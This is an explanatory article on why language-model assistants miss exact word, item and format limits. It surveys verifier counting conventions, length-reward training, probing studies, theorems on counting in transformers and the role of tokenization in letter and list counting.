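# Why AI assistants miss exact word counts, item counts and format limits, and what this shows about following specifications

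## What an exact count asks of a language model

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for a summary of exactly 100 words, five ideas for a party, or a product description under 150 characters. Each of these requests contains a quantitative instruction, which sets a number the output must meet. The instruction is part of the specification, which is everything a response should satisfy, including the request itself. The language models behind these assistants usually write a fluent answer of about the right size, but often miss the number by a little.

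Some misses are very small. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models short factual questions with limits of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Asked to name the largest planet in the solar system in exactly five words, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet." When the researchers worded the same limit differently, it wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet here.", which is six words. Under the plainest wording, the answers of eleven models were off by 0.71 words on average, but only about half of the answers matched the stated number exactly.

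A person would fix this by crossing out "here", but the way a language model produces text prevents it from deleting a word within its answer.

### How a model produces text

Language models read and write tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, according to OpenAI's developer help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that models do not simply use words because new words keep appearing as a collection of text grows, so a vocabulary of whole words would never be complete. A fixed set of fragments can combine into words that never occurred in training.

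Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the tokens so far and produces the next one. Software adds that token to the text and runs the network again. Later passes can't delete earlier tokens, so to end a sentence on the twelfth word, a model has to produce tokens one at a time that complete the sentence at exactly that word.

Chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, loosens this restriction because the model can draft a sentence there, number its words and try again. OpenAI's reasoning models do this in tokens that the user does not see as part of the answer. Results on exact counts therefore depend on whether a test allowed such reasoning. Zhan and colleagues set reasoning to "none" for GPT-5.5, so their figures for that model describe answers written without it.

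Two kinds of training matter here. In preference training, developers train a model towards responses that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. A rater who compares two summaries probably looks at clarity and accuracy and is unlikely to count words, so a good summary of 97 words may well beat a stiff one of 100. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier, which is a program that checks whether an output meets a stated constraint, decides the reward. Length suits this method because a program can count it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained models with the reward

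R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c),

where L is the number of words in the response and c is the number the user asked for. A response of 99 words to a request for 100 earns 0.99. So does a response of 3,960 words to a request for 4,000. This reward pays for closeness in proportion to the target, and an exact hit earns only slightly more than a near miss.

Researchers use a linear probe to test whether a network's internal activations contain a count. They record the activations while the network writes, then train a linear model to predict a quantity from them, such as the number of words so far. If the predictions are accurate on new texts, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it.

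### One text, several counts

A program that checks for "exactly 12 words" needs a precise definition of a word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* counts 11 tokens in Wayne Gretzky's saying "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". Split at the spaces, the saying has 9 words. It has 41 characters with spaces and 33 without. OpenAI's rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token gives about 8 words, which is reasonable as an estimate but wrong as an exact count.

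Even the count of 9 depends on a convention. Jurafsky and Martin point out that "I'm" is one written word but two grammatical ones, a pronoun and a verb. "Don't" divides in the same way, which would make the count 10. Another of their example sentences has 16 words, or 18 if the comma and the full stop count. Chinese has no spaces between words, and one of their Chinese sentences has 3 words under one standard, 5 under another and 7 if each character counts as a word.

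Verifiers count words in different ways. Zhan and colleagues split the whole visible output at whitespace, so headings count, as do list markers followed by a space. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, removes punctuation before splitting. GNU's *What Constitutes a Word or Symbol?*, part of a programming tutorial, describes a counter that treats a hyphen like a space, so "multiply-by-seven" is three words. Suppose a user asks for five words and gets the heading "# Answer" with the bullet "- Jupiter is a gas-giant planet." below it.

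| Rule | What it counts | Words |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone, split at spaces | Jupiter, is, a, gas-giant, planet | 5 |
| *CAPITU* | The same, plus "Answer" | 6 |
| GNU | "gas" and "giant" separately, plus "Answer" | 7 |
| Zhan and colleagues | The sentence, "Answer", the "#" and the "-" | 8 |

*Logical AI OS* (2026) uses another measure of length, designed for text that mixes scripts. Each Chinese character counts as one, as does each unbroken run of Latin letters or digits. Punctuation, emoji and markup are not counted.

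Item counts have the same problem. The checker code for *MathIF*, a benchmark by Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), counts a line as a bullet point if it starts with an asterisk or a hyphen. A numbered list of five items therefore counts as zero bullets, while indented sub-points and horizontal rules made of hyphens each count as one. The accompanying instruction shows the expected format, so a model that writes a numbered list has departed from the specification, though the same list would satisfy a user who had only typed "give me five tips".

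Some benchmarks allow for harmless differences. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check. It reports a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the response with the bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and it accepts the response if any version complies. An answer that fails only because it opens with "Sure, here it is:" can then pass. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that was too long can also pass, because deleting the first line may bring the count under the limit.

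### The steps of an exact answer

Even if the user and the verifier agree on how to count, the model still has to read the target, track its progress, plan an ending that fits, and stop.

If a model fails to read the target, the length of its output does not change with the target. Zhan and colleagues recorded something like this for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers averaged 2.85, 2.89 and 2.93 words for targets of 8, 10 and 12. They could not rule out that their software had saved only part of each response, so they left the model out of their main comparisons. When output length barely changes across targets, there is reason to check the test setup before attributing the result to the model.

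Tracking means keeping a running count of words while writing in tokens. When it fails, errors should fall on both sides of the target and grow with it, since small slips can add up more over 800 words than over 12. Tracking is nearly trivial in a numbered list because each item's number shows the count so far, while ordinary prose has no such markers.

Meeting an exact count takes planning, which is easy to overlook. Asked for five words, GPT-4o mini wrote "The capital of France is Paris.", which is six. It had used all five words by "is", so even a perfect running count would not have helped at that point. It needed to begin differently, with a sentence such as "Paris is France's capital city." Planning failures tend to look like natural sentences that are one word too short or too long, or like correct sentences with padding, such as the "here" after Jupiter.

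The model must produce a special token to end its response. It may do this too late, after adding an offer of further help to the required words, or far too soon. Under one wording of the five-word limit, DeepSeek Chat answered the planet question with the single word "Jupiter", although it wrote the correct five-word sentence under the plain wording. The output alone doesn't show whether the model failed to stop at the right place or treated the instruction as a demand for brevity.

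### Rival explanations for a miss

The model may track only roughly how much it has written, which would be enough for "about a hundred words" but not for exactly 100. If so, a probe should recover the length only approximately, and the model should do just as badly when its whole task is to count the words in a finished text. If a probe could recover the exact length from runs that miss the target, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. Zhang and colleagues provide partial evidence from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their probes could estimate the final length of a response from activations at its last token as early as the second layer, and at its first token from around the tenth layer on. But they reported correlations, and estimates can correlate strongly with the true length and still be several words off. A network might also get a fair estimate of length just from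 the position of the current token. A failed probe would not be conclusive either, since a network could store a count in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

The model may instead form the count but fail to use it in its output. The best support for this would be a probe that reads the exact count in runs that miss the target, and an intervention in which researchers alter the internal count and the text ends earlier or later to match. This explanation would be weaker if the runs that miss were the ones where the internal count was wrong.

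Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) argue in *Plan-and-Write* that modern models can already count and need only a procedure, so their prompt tells the model to count words as it writes. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) also has the model keep count in its text, using countdown markers, and reports that it meets the exact length far more often than with plain prompts. These gains don't show whether models have an internal count they fail to use or no internal count at all, because a written counter would help in either case.

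A third explanation is that the model can meet an exact count, but training has led it not to, either by favouring responses of a certain habitual length or by never rewarding exactness. Misses should then lean towards the length the model would have written anyway, and they should shrink once exactness is rewarded. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) derives verbal rules for how small changes to a prompt affect a model. One rule, which fits this explanation, is that a word limit close to the model's natural length often fails to set the length, and a minimum has to be very high to have an effect. But a coarse internal count predicts much the same thing, since a model that cannot tell 100 words from 105 would also respond only to large changes in the target. Evidence against the training explanation would be errors spread evenly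 around the target, or misses that persist after long training in which only exact hits earn a reward.

Finally, the model may have read the instruction differently from the person who wrote it. It may use another counting convention, or take "exactly 100" loosely, as people sometimes do. If it uses another convention, its wrong counts should be correct under some other reasonable rule, and the errors should disappear when the prompt states the rule. A different convention could explain the gas-giant answer above, but not "Jupiter is the largest planet here.", which has six words under every rule in the table.

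Zhan and colleagues asked five people to judge whether their instructions were loosely worded. All five read two of the wordings as requiring exactly the stated number, yet models complied with one 12.2 percentage points less often than with the other. Ambiguity that people would notice therefore doesn't explain the difference, though the models may still treat one wording as a weaker demand.

The first two explanations describe a capability gap, in which the model cannot compute, keep or use the quantity it needs. The third describes an incentive gap, in which training rewarded something other than meeting the stated number. Misreading the request fits neither category. The causes can mix, and a model might miss a 12-word target for one reason and a 1,200-word target for another.

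### Why successful training leaves the cause open

If a model starts to meet word limits once a verifier rewards it for doing so, this doesn't show that it could have met them all along and lacked only the incentive, because training changes the network. Better scores could mean that the reward brought out an existing ability, connected an existing count to the decision to stop, or built a counter from nothing.

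An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how hard the separation is. They first trained four small open models only to state how many words a text contains. This barely changed how well the models followed length instructions. On one benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.9 to 40.7 points and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. They then added RLVR with the length reward. After this, the models that had practised counting scored 3.93 points higher on average than models given only the reward training.

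Practice at counting was evidently not enough by itself, but it helped once a reward depended on length. This fits the explanation that the models form a count but don't use it. It fits about as well with the models lacking an incentive, since nothing rewarded them for using what they had practised until the second stage. Counting a finished text may also be a different skill from keeping count while writing one, in which case the first stage trained only part of what the task needs.

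The amount of training needed and the reach of its effect would be better evidence than the final score of whether the model already had the ability. If brief training on five-word answers also made a model exact at 200 words, or at character counts, the ability was probably already there, since so little training is unlikely to have created it. Gains limited to the trained range would suggest a new, narrow skill. Probes and interventions on the model before this training would also help. If they showed that the model already keeps an exact count and that the count influences where the text ends, a lack of ability would explain little of the failure.

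Failed training is just as hard to interpret. If the reward function gives 0.99 for a near miss, a model may remain one word off because fixing the last word adds so little reward. The method Zhang and colleagues used reduces this problem somewhat, because it scores each response relative to others written for the same prompt, which magnifies small differences when all the responses receive similar rewards. A fairer test of capability would give full reward for an exact count and none otherwise, but a model that almost never produces the exact count would then have very little to learn from.

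## What mathematical results say about counting in transformers

The language models behind AI assistants are transformers, neural networks in which each position in a text collects information from earlier positions through an operation called attention. The theorems show that transformers need more resources to count as the text gets longer, but that the amount needed is small at the lengths most people ask for. They don't show that transformers are unable to count exactly, which would explain most missed word limits.

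### Why an average loses the total

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the length of the list is the embedding dimension. An attention head scores every token in view and uses a formula called softmax to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' vectors.

An average depends on the proportion of each kind of token, not on how many there are. Suppose an attention head weights all tokens equally, and each "a" has the value 1 while every other token has the value 0. The head outputs 1/3 for "a b b" and also for "a b b a b b", which has twice as many a's. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) use this doubling argument in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* to show that a transformer with no information about positions cannot count in texts of varying length.

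A marker that occurs exactly once in the text is enough to get around this. In a text of n tokens, the marker's share of the average is 1/n, and the share of a word that occurs k times is k/n. Dividing the second share by the first gives k. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) describes this as a plausible way for transformers to count selected tokens.

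Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, worked out what the averaging costs. Their model is a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a sentence, which is close to counting words. If the layer added up its inputs instead of averaging them, every space would move the output by the same step, and one fixed set of parameters would count exactly at any length. With softmax, a text of n spaces puts the output at a fraction

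n / (n + γ)

of the way along a line, where γ is the weight of an end marker relative to one space. The steps shrink as n grows. With γ = 100, the hundredth space moves the output only about a quarter as far as the first one did. With γ = 10,000 it moves it 98% as far, so the steps are nearly even, but each is only about 0.0001 long and a later part of the network has to magnify it.

With finite parameters, softmax attention therefore never gives the exact count as a plain number, but rounding its output gives the right count. For rounding to work, γ must grow roughly with the square of the largest count L, and the lengths of the parameter vectors must grow roughly with L. Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a fixed length, and its position changes how fast the parameters must grow. Placed after attention with a learned scale, it lowers the growth to L^0.75.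 This surprised the researchers, because rescaling discards the magnitude that carries the count.

With a fixed rescaling before attention, a network can count only up to a hard limit on the order of e^√d, where d is the embedding dimension. For a model with thousands of dimensions, this limit is far beyond the length of any text. A network can also avoid the growing parameters by storing a separate output vector for each possible count, but the number of vectors then grows with the largest count.

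### Counting one token among many

Yehudai and colleagues study a task with more distractions, counting how often the last token of a sequence occurs in it. Whether a transformer can do this depends on the embedding dimension d and the vocabulary size m, the number of different tokens.

If d is at least as large as m, every token can have its own coordinate. For example, token 4's embedding can be 1 in coordinate 4 and 0 elsewhere. Averaging these embeddings over the text and multiplying by the text's length gives a histogram, in which coordinate j holds the number of times token j has occurred. Another layer then extracts the queried token's count. The version with a single attention head needs d to be more than twice m, because half the coordinates hold the histogram and the other half hold the queried token.

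Real vocabularies are much larger than the embedding dimension, so the embeddings overlap, and every occurrence of one token adds a little to the reading for another. Once m is at least 2d, some pair of embeddings of length 1 must overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1). Take d = 100 and a text of 100 tokens, half of them the queried token and half the token that overlaps with it. The histogram then reads

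50 + 50/√199 ≈ 53.5

instead of 50. The general theorem states that whatever embeddings a model uses, there are texts of n tokens for which this method is off by at least 0.25√n.

A different method works for any vocabulary. The attention head gives weight only to tokens that match the queried one. If there are c matches, each gets a weight of 1/c, and a coordinate that marks the last position lets the network extract that number. The network then has to turn 1/c back into c, which gets harder as c rises because consecutive values of 1/c get closer together. The gap between 1/5 and 1/6 is 0.033, while the gap between 1/50 and 1/51 is 0.0004.

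A feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, performs the inversion. With the units Yehudai and colleagues consider, such a layer can only produce a function made of straight pieces. The curve 1/x bends so sharply near zero that one straight piece stays within half a count of it for only a few neighbouring counts. The number of pieces, and therefore the layer's width, must grow in proportion to the largest count. Their construction uses four units per count. The attention scores must also grow, with the logarithm of the text's length, and Yehudai and colleagues suspect that training at low numerical precision may have trouble reaching such values.

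These results cover only two methods, and another might do better. Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit on every transformer with one attention layer, for the harder task of finding how often the most common token occurs. Their proof supposes that two people each hold half of the text. If a small attention layer could solve the task, the two could use it to check whether their halves share a token while exchanging fewer bits than that check requires. The embedding dimension, multiplied by the number of heads and the bits of precision, must therefore grow with the vocabulary or the length of the text, whichever is smaller. The proof doesn't cover transformers with two layers, though Yehudai and colleagues expect a similar limit there.

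A request to use no word more than twice resembles this harder task. A word limit is much easier because the network only has to distinguish tokens that begin a word from tokens that don't. Vocabulary size then doesn't matter, provided the embeddings mark where words begin, which depends on the tokenization. For limits on total length, the relevant requirement is the one Shaffy and colleagues calculated.

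Yehudai and colleagues also tested whether the predicted threshold appears in trained models. They trained two-layer transformers with dimensions from 8 to 128 on vocabularies of 5 to 150 tokens, and recorded the vocabulary size at which accuracy fell below 80%. On both tasks, this size rose roughly in line with the dimension, as the theory predicts. But to keep the average count at ten, they made every sequence ten times as long as its vocabulary, so the longer sequences may explain part of the drop in accuracy at larger vocabularies.

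The paper's first version tested Google's Gemini 1.5 by asking it how often a number appeared in an array. The model's error grew with the variety of numbers in the array, and was smaller on arrays of the same length with only two different numbers. It is unclear whether a shortage of dimensions explains this, since a large model presumably has far more dimensions than such an array has different numbers. The current version uses small open models instead, including Google's Gemma 2 2B.

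### A programming language for what transformers can count

C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs translate into transformers. At every position of a text, a program can hold true-or-false values and whole numbers. It can count the positions so far at which some condition is true, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. A check for a five-word limit takes three lines:

- W(i): token i begins a word and comes after the start of the answer.
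- C(i): the number of positions up to i at which W is true.
- F(i): C(i) equals 5.

Once F is true, the fifth word has begun and no later token may begin another. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* that C-RASP programs of a given depth are exactly as expressive as transformers of the same depth that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. The program counts only words after the start of the answer, and it checks that condition by counting at least one start marker. This nests one count inside another, so two layers are enough. The program only detects that the limit has been reached, and these theorems don't address how to plan a sentence that ends there.

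The main use of C-RASP is to predict length generalisation, meaning whether a model trained on short inputs stays correct on longer ones. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a guarantee for an idealised form of training, which always picks a transformer close to the simplest one that makes no mistakes on the training inputs. If a C-RASP program solves the task and the training inputs are long enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs twice as long. The theorem gives no usable figure for how long the training inputs must be, and according to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), later work showed that no general method can compute one for every C-RASP program.

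Huang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The models generalised on majority (deciding which of two symbols is more frequent), which C-RASP can express, but failed on parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even), which it cannot. Of 17 simple formal languages from earlier research, 13 have a C-RASP program and four provably have none, and the models' successes and failures matched that division. The theory therefore predicts that, with no upper limit on the number of items, "an even number of bullets" is a harder condition for a transformer to meet than "more bullets than paragraphs".

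*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do. The predictions of one theory, C-RASP, matched experiments most often. They were correct on 13 of 16 tasks for length generalisation and 12 of 17 for pretrained language models. C-RASP's main weakness is retrieval, because it treats attention as a uniform average. It therefore wrongly predicts failure on a task where the network must look up what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol.

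C-RASP also understates how much transformers can count, because it allows only sums of counts. In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved that transformers can test any combination of polynomial inequalities between token counts, even without information about positions. One such condition is whether the product of the counts of "nvidia", "intel" and "deal" in a text exceeds a threshold. They also trained transformers on some of the conditions outside C-RASP, such as whether the square of one count is at least as large as another count, and found that the models learned them efficiently. A limit of exactly 100 words requires only two linear inequalities, at least 100 and at most 100.

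### Learning to count past the training range

Chang and Bisk got much less encouraging results on a task that looks easier. Their models had one, two or four layers and read a row of identical symbols, writing the running count at each one. Chang and Bisk trained the models on counts up to 50 and tested them on counts up to 100. To teach the models the names of the larger numbers, they added training sequences that listed the numbers from 1 to 100. The models learned to recite these sequences perfectly but scored 0% on counts above 50.

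Models did better with a second format, in which each row began with a starting number, such as 45, and the model counted on from there. In training, the model therefore used number words up to 100 without ever seeing a row of more than 50 symbols. Results depended on how the network represents positions. Four-layer models with rotary encoding, which conveys the distance between tokens, reached 98.9% on rows of 51 to 100 symbols, while the other four schemes ranged from 46% to 84%. These figures are from the best of five training runs. Even the rotary models failed when the test rows were four times as long as the training rows.

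Training on a second symbol helped most. When four-layer models with rotary encoding or no position encoding also learned to count b's up to 100, they counted a's up to 100 perfectly, despite training on counts of a's only up to 50. Older recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a stored state, did not need this extra training. A single-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, generalised perfectly on all the counting tasks. Chang and Bisk conclude that it is safer to train transformers on the whole range of counts.

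Chang and Bisk's task requires a different kind of output from a C-RASP program, so their results need not contradict the C-RASP results, even though counting is the basic operation of that language. A C-RASP program outputs yes or no, and a comparison such as "more a's than b's" works the same way at any size. Chang and Bisk's task required the model to output the count itself, and a model that has never seen 73 symbols has had no chance to link that quantity with the token "73". To follow a word limit, a model has to connect the number in the request with a quantity of text and then compare the text so far with it. It has far more training examples to draw on for a limit of 12 words than for one of 3,700.

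### What written steps add

All of these results concern a single forward pass. With chain of thought, a transformer that writes enough steps can in principle simulate any computer program. Without those steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which fixed-depth circuits can solve at any input length. Counting and parity are both in this class, so in theory neither requires written steps.

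The steps do make the task easier to learn, because each one is small. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a C-RASP program that solves parity by alternately writing "even" and "odd" until the words outnumber the 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. For the input 1101, which has three 1s, it writes "even, odd, even, odd". At each step, the program only has to compare two counts and check the previous word. Numbering the words of a draft similarly simplifies a word count, since each new number depends only on the one before.

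Kraus and colleagues also prove that, with a fixed set of symbols, the C-RASP guarantee for longer inputs never covers problems outside TC⁰, even with chain of thought. The obstacles are copying strings that contain repetitions and finding the latest entry for a given item. They show that giving each position a unique label and having the model write down every change of value removes both obstacles. In their experiments, small transformers trained with ordinary written steps did not generalise to longer parity problems, and the labels improved length generalisation.

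The failures that Yehudai and colleagues saw in Gemma 2 2B fit this account. They let the model write out its steps while it counted how often a number appeared in an array, and its error still rose with the array's length. In one case it went through the array item by item and added correctly, but it inserted a 2 that wasn't there and arrived at 7 instead of 6. In another it wrote a short Python program that it couldn't run and invented an output of 10, when the true count was 11.

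### From theorem to assistant

None of these theorems rules out counting to 100. Yehudai and colleagues describe a way to invert 1/x that takes 400 feed-forward units for counts up to 100. Chang and Bisk's small models have 4,096 units in each feed-forward layer, enough for counts up to 1,024 by the same construction. In the model of Shaffy and colleagues, a count of 100 requires the end marker's weight to be on the order of 10,000 times that of a space. Because softmax is exponential, a score difference of about 9 produces that ratio.

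The lower bounds also describe the worst input, which may not resemble ordinary text. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions and random embeddings, so that two different tokens typically overlap by about 1/64. A text with 1,000 copies of one unrelated token would shift the histogram's count for another token by about 16. With 1,000 different unrelated tokens, the overlaps are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.5. Ordinary prose repeats some words and real embeddings aren't random, so its error would lie somewhere between these two figures, and a worst-case bound is little help in estimating it.

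The positive theorems also leave a gap, because they prove that suitable parameters exist but not that training finds them. Shaffy and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that decides parity at every length. Yet when Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, the models got only 50% to 59% of those training examples right, which is close to guessing. In the comparison of seven theories, predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes linking formal results to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

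Majority is the most informative task for understanding commercial assistants. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of at most 32 symbols, and these models solved the task at 256, so the architecture can compare two counts and training can teach it to. With reasoning switched off, none of the five pretrained language models they tested solved it at 128 symbols, but GPT-5 did with reasoning on. The failure without reasoning must come from something other than a limit of the architecture, such as the tokenization, the training data, or having to learn many tasks at once.

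Architectural limits like those these theorems describe could contribute to a model missing a 4,000-word target, but they cannot explain why a model writes six words about Jupiter when asked for five.

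## How much of the failure comes from tokenization

Language models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. This popular explanation for counting errors accounts fairly well for mistakes on questions about letters, but it explains little of the trouble models have counting the items in a list. The experiments on tokenization also don't test counting words while writing them, which is the case that matters most for word limits.

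### How a tokenizer hides letters

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (a plain English letter takes one byte) and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Strawberry", which becomes "Straw" and "berry". The tokenizer replaces each token with an identification number, which the network uses to look up an embedding. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the word has two r's, so the model has to learn this from its training text.

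That text seldom helps, because people rarely mention which letters a word contains when any reader can see them. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) studied how slowly models pick up this knowledge. They trained small models of about 10 million parameters on 19 artificial editing tasks, 12 of which involved letters, such as removing every "r" from a sentence or writing it backwards. None of the tasks involved counting. They used invented vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 tokens, with words all of the same length.

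Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed low for much of the training and then rose suddenly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer words, roughly in proportion to √(V × k), where V is the number of tokens and k is the number of letters in each. Quadrupling the vocabulary therefore roughly doubles the training needed. When Cosma and colleagues added a small module that gave the network access to the letters in each token, models learned the tasks early at every vocabulary size. These models are tiny, but the comparison isolates the cause well because only the access to letters changed.

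### Splitting the same string in different ways

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested commercial models whose tokenizers they could not change, so they changed the punctuation in the test strings instead. Each string was a random mixture of a's and b's, which a tokenizer would normally merge into chunks of two to four letters. Spaces, commas and quotation marks broke up these chunks. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's, either directly or by writing a running count after each letter, and used 1,000 strings for each range of lengths.

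| Format of the string | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, written count | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, written count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| a b b a | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| a, b, b, a | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Only the format with quotation marks gives every letter its own token. In the formats that use just spaces or commas, a letter often shares a token with the space or comma next to it.

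Giving each letter its own token and having the model write out its count worked far better together than either did alone. On the longer strings, separating the letters hardly helped if the model answered directly, and writing out the count didn't help at all if the letters stayed merged. This makes sense, because the model can only add 1 for each "a" if it can tell how many a's the next token contains. When it got a merged string wrong, its answer was always too low, which fits the researchers' suggestion that it overlooked letters inside tokens such as "abaa".

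Tokenization can't account for all of the errors, though. GPT-4o mini still got 44% of the longer strings wrong when every letter had its own token and it wrote out its count. It also counted rare letters better than common ones, with 61.6% accuracy for "z" and 51.9% for "e" in separated strings of 80 to 100 letters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which always wrote out its count, did best when the letters were separated by commas and spaces. Its accuracy on the longer strings was then 91.4%, compared with 50.6% for merged letters. With full separation it fell slightly to 87.3%, perhaps because the written steps became so long.

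The 2025 follow-up repeated the counting results for GPT-4o mini and added sorting and reversing. Putting sequences of 5 to 10 digits in list format raised sorting accuracy from 56.2% to 84.4%, but for letters it rose only from 24.6% to 32.0%. At 15 to 20 digits, list format raised accuracy only from 0.8% to 4.8%, so clearer input helped little when the task was already too hard for the model.

Besides changing the tokens, added punctuation makes the input longer and less like ordinary text, and the choice of separator can affect how far a model counts. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, therefore left words unchanged and looked for properties that predicted errors. They asked seven models about words of 4 to 10 letters and allowed only a number as the answer. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, and GPT-4o was correct 89% of the time.

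The number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to whether the count was right, with an average correlation of −0.05. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21). Tokenization had a clearer effect when the task was to give a letter's position. On that task, the best predictor of an error by GPT-4o was the length of the token that contained the letter.

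These findings conflict less with the earlier experiment than they seem to. Uzan and Pinter compared words stored as one token with words split into several, but all of the words contained merged letters. Splitting a word into three tokens instead of one still leaves most of its letters merged, so the weak correlation is little evidence of what would happen if each letter had its own token.

### Models that read bytes

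Models that read text as bytes provide a more direct test. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte models and subword models, which use an ordinary tokenizer, at matching sizes from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested both on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and editing tasks that does not include counting letters. The subword models scored between 70% and 81%, rising with size, while all the byte models scored above 99%.

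A byte model does more computation than a subword model on the same text because it processes several times as many positions. Wang and colleagues also gave their byte models two additions that the subword models lacked. But extra computation is unlikely to explain why the smallest byte model beat a subword model 15 times its size.

A model that reads bytes can still do poorly on letter-level tasks if it soon merges those bytes into larger units. The Byte Latent Transformer, which does most of its processing on groups of bytes, scored only 54.1% on the same benchmark. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, tested this by further training small 12-layer models on letter-editing tasks. A model that worked on bytes throughout scored 94.0%, against 35.5% for a subword model. When ten of the twelve layers worked on whole words, the score fell to zero.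 Letting attention in those ten layers reach individual bytes again raised it to 64.0%.

Edman and Fraser also note that some ordinary subword models, given a few examples, score nearly 100% on letter editing in Amharic, although they were trained on very little Amharic text. A likely reason is that their tokenizers contain no merged tokens for the Amharic script, so the models process it byte by byte.

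### Letter counting in newer models

Tokens hide the letters in a word, and newer models often get around this by spelling the word out before they answer. Spelling gives each letter its own token, much as the quotation marks did for GPT-4o mini. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measured the benefit on practical tasks that depend on individual characters. GPT-4 never succeeded at reconstructing a text from a log of keystrokes, while GPT-5, which reasons before answering, succeeded every time. On the typing tasks, GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per answer and GPT-4 used 22. Cutting the reasoning budget of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, from high to low reduced its accuracy at restoring text with garbled characters from 47% to 20%.

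The strawberry question has become a poor test because models may have memorised the answer, so unfamiliar words are a better measure. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models answered the question correctly in November 2025 but still failed on slight variations, including made-up words and misspellings. It also presents evidence that developers had trained models on the question. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the assistant could now count the r's in "strawberry", and users soon found that it failed on "cranberry", according to TechRadar (2026).

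Even when models miscount letters, the way tokens hide spelling is not the only cause. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that small open models can form the right letter count and then suppress it in late layers.

### Lists in which nothing is hidden

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) found that models counted list items less accurately when each item was a single token than when items broke into fragments. If merged tokens were the main obstacle to counting in general, the reverse should be true. They asked seven open models to count the items in the same 1,300 lists and answer with only an integer. The lists had 3 to 15 items of five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words in mixed scripts, and random strings of consonants and digits.

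The tokenizer of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, split one list of 11 common words into 11 tokens and a list of 11 random strings into 49. Every model counted the random strings more accurately.

| Model | Common words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% |
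| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% |

Random strings are also easier to tell apart than common words, which may have outweighed some harm from fragmentation. The scores on common words are harder to explain by tokenization, because those lists had about one token per item, the best case for counting, and most of the models still got many of them wrong.

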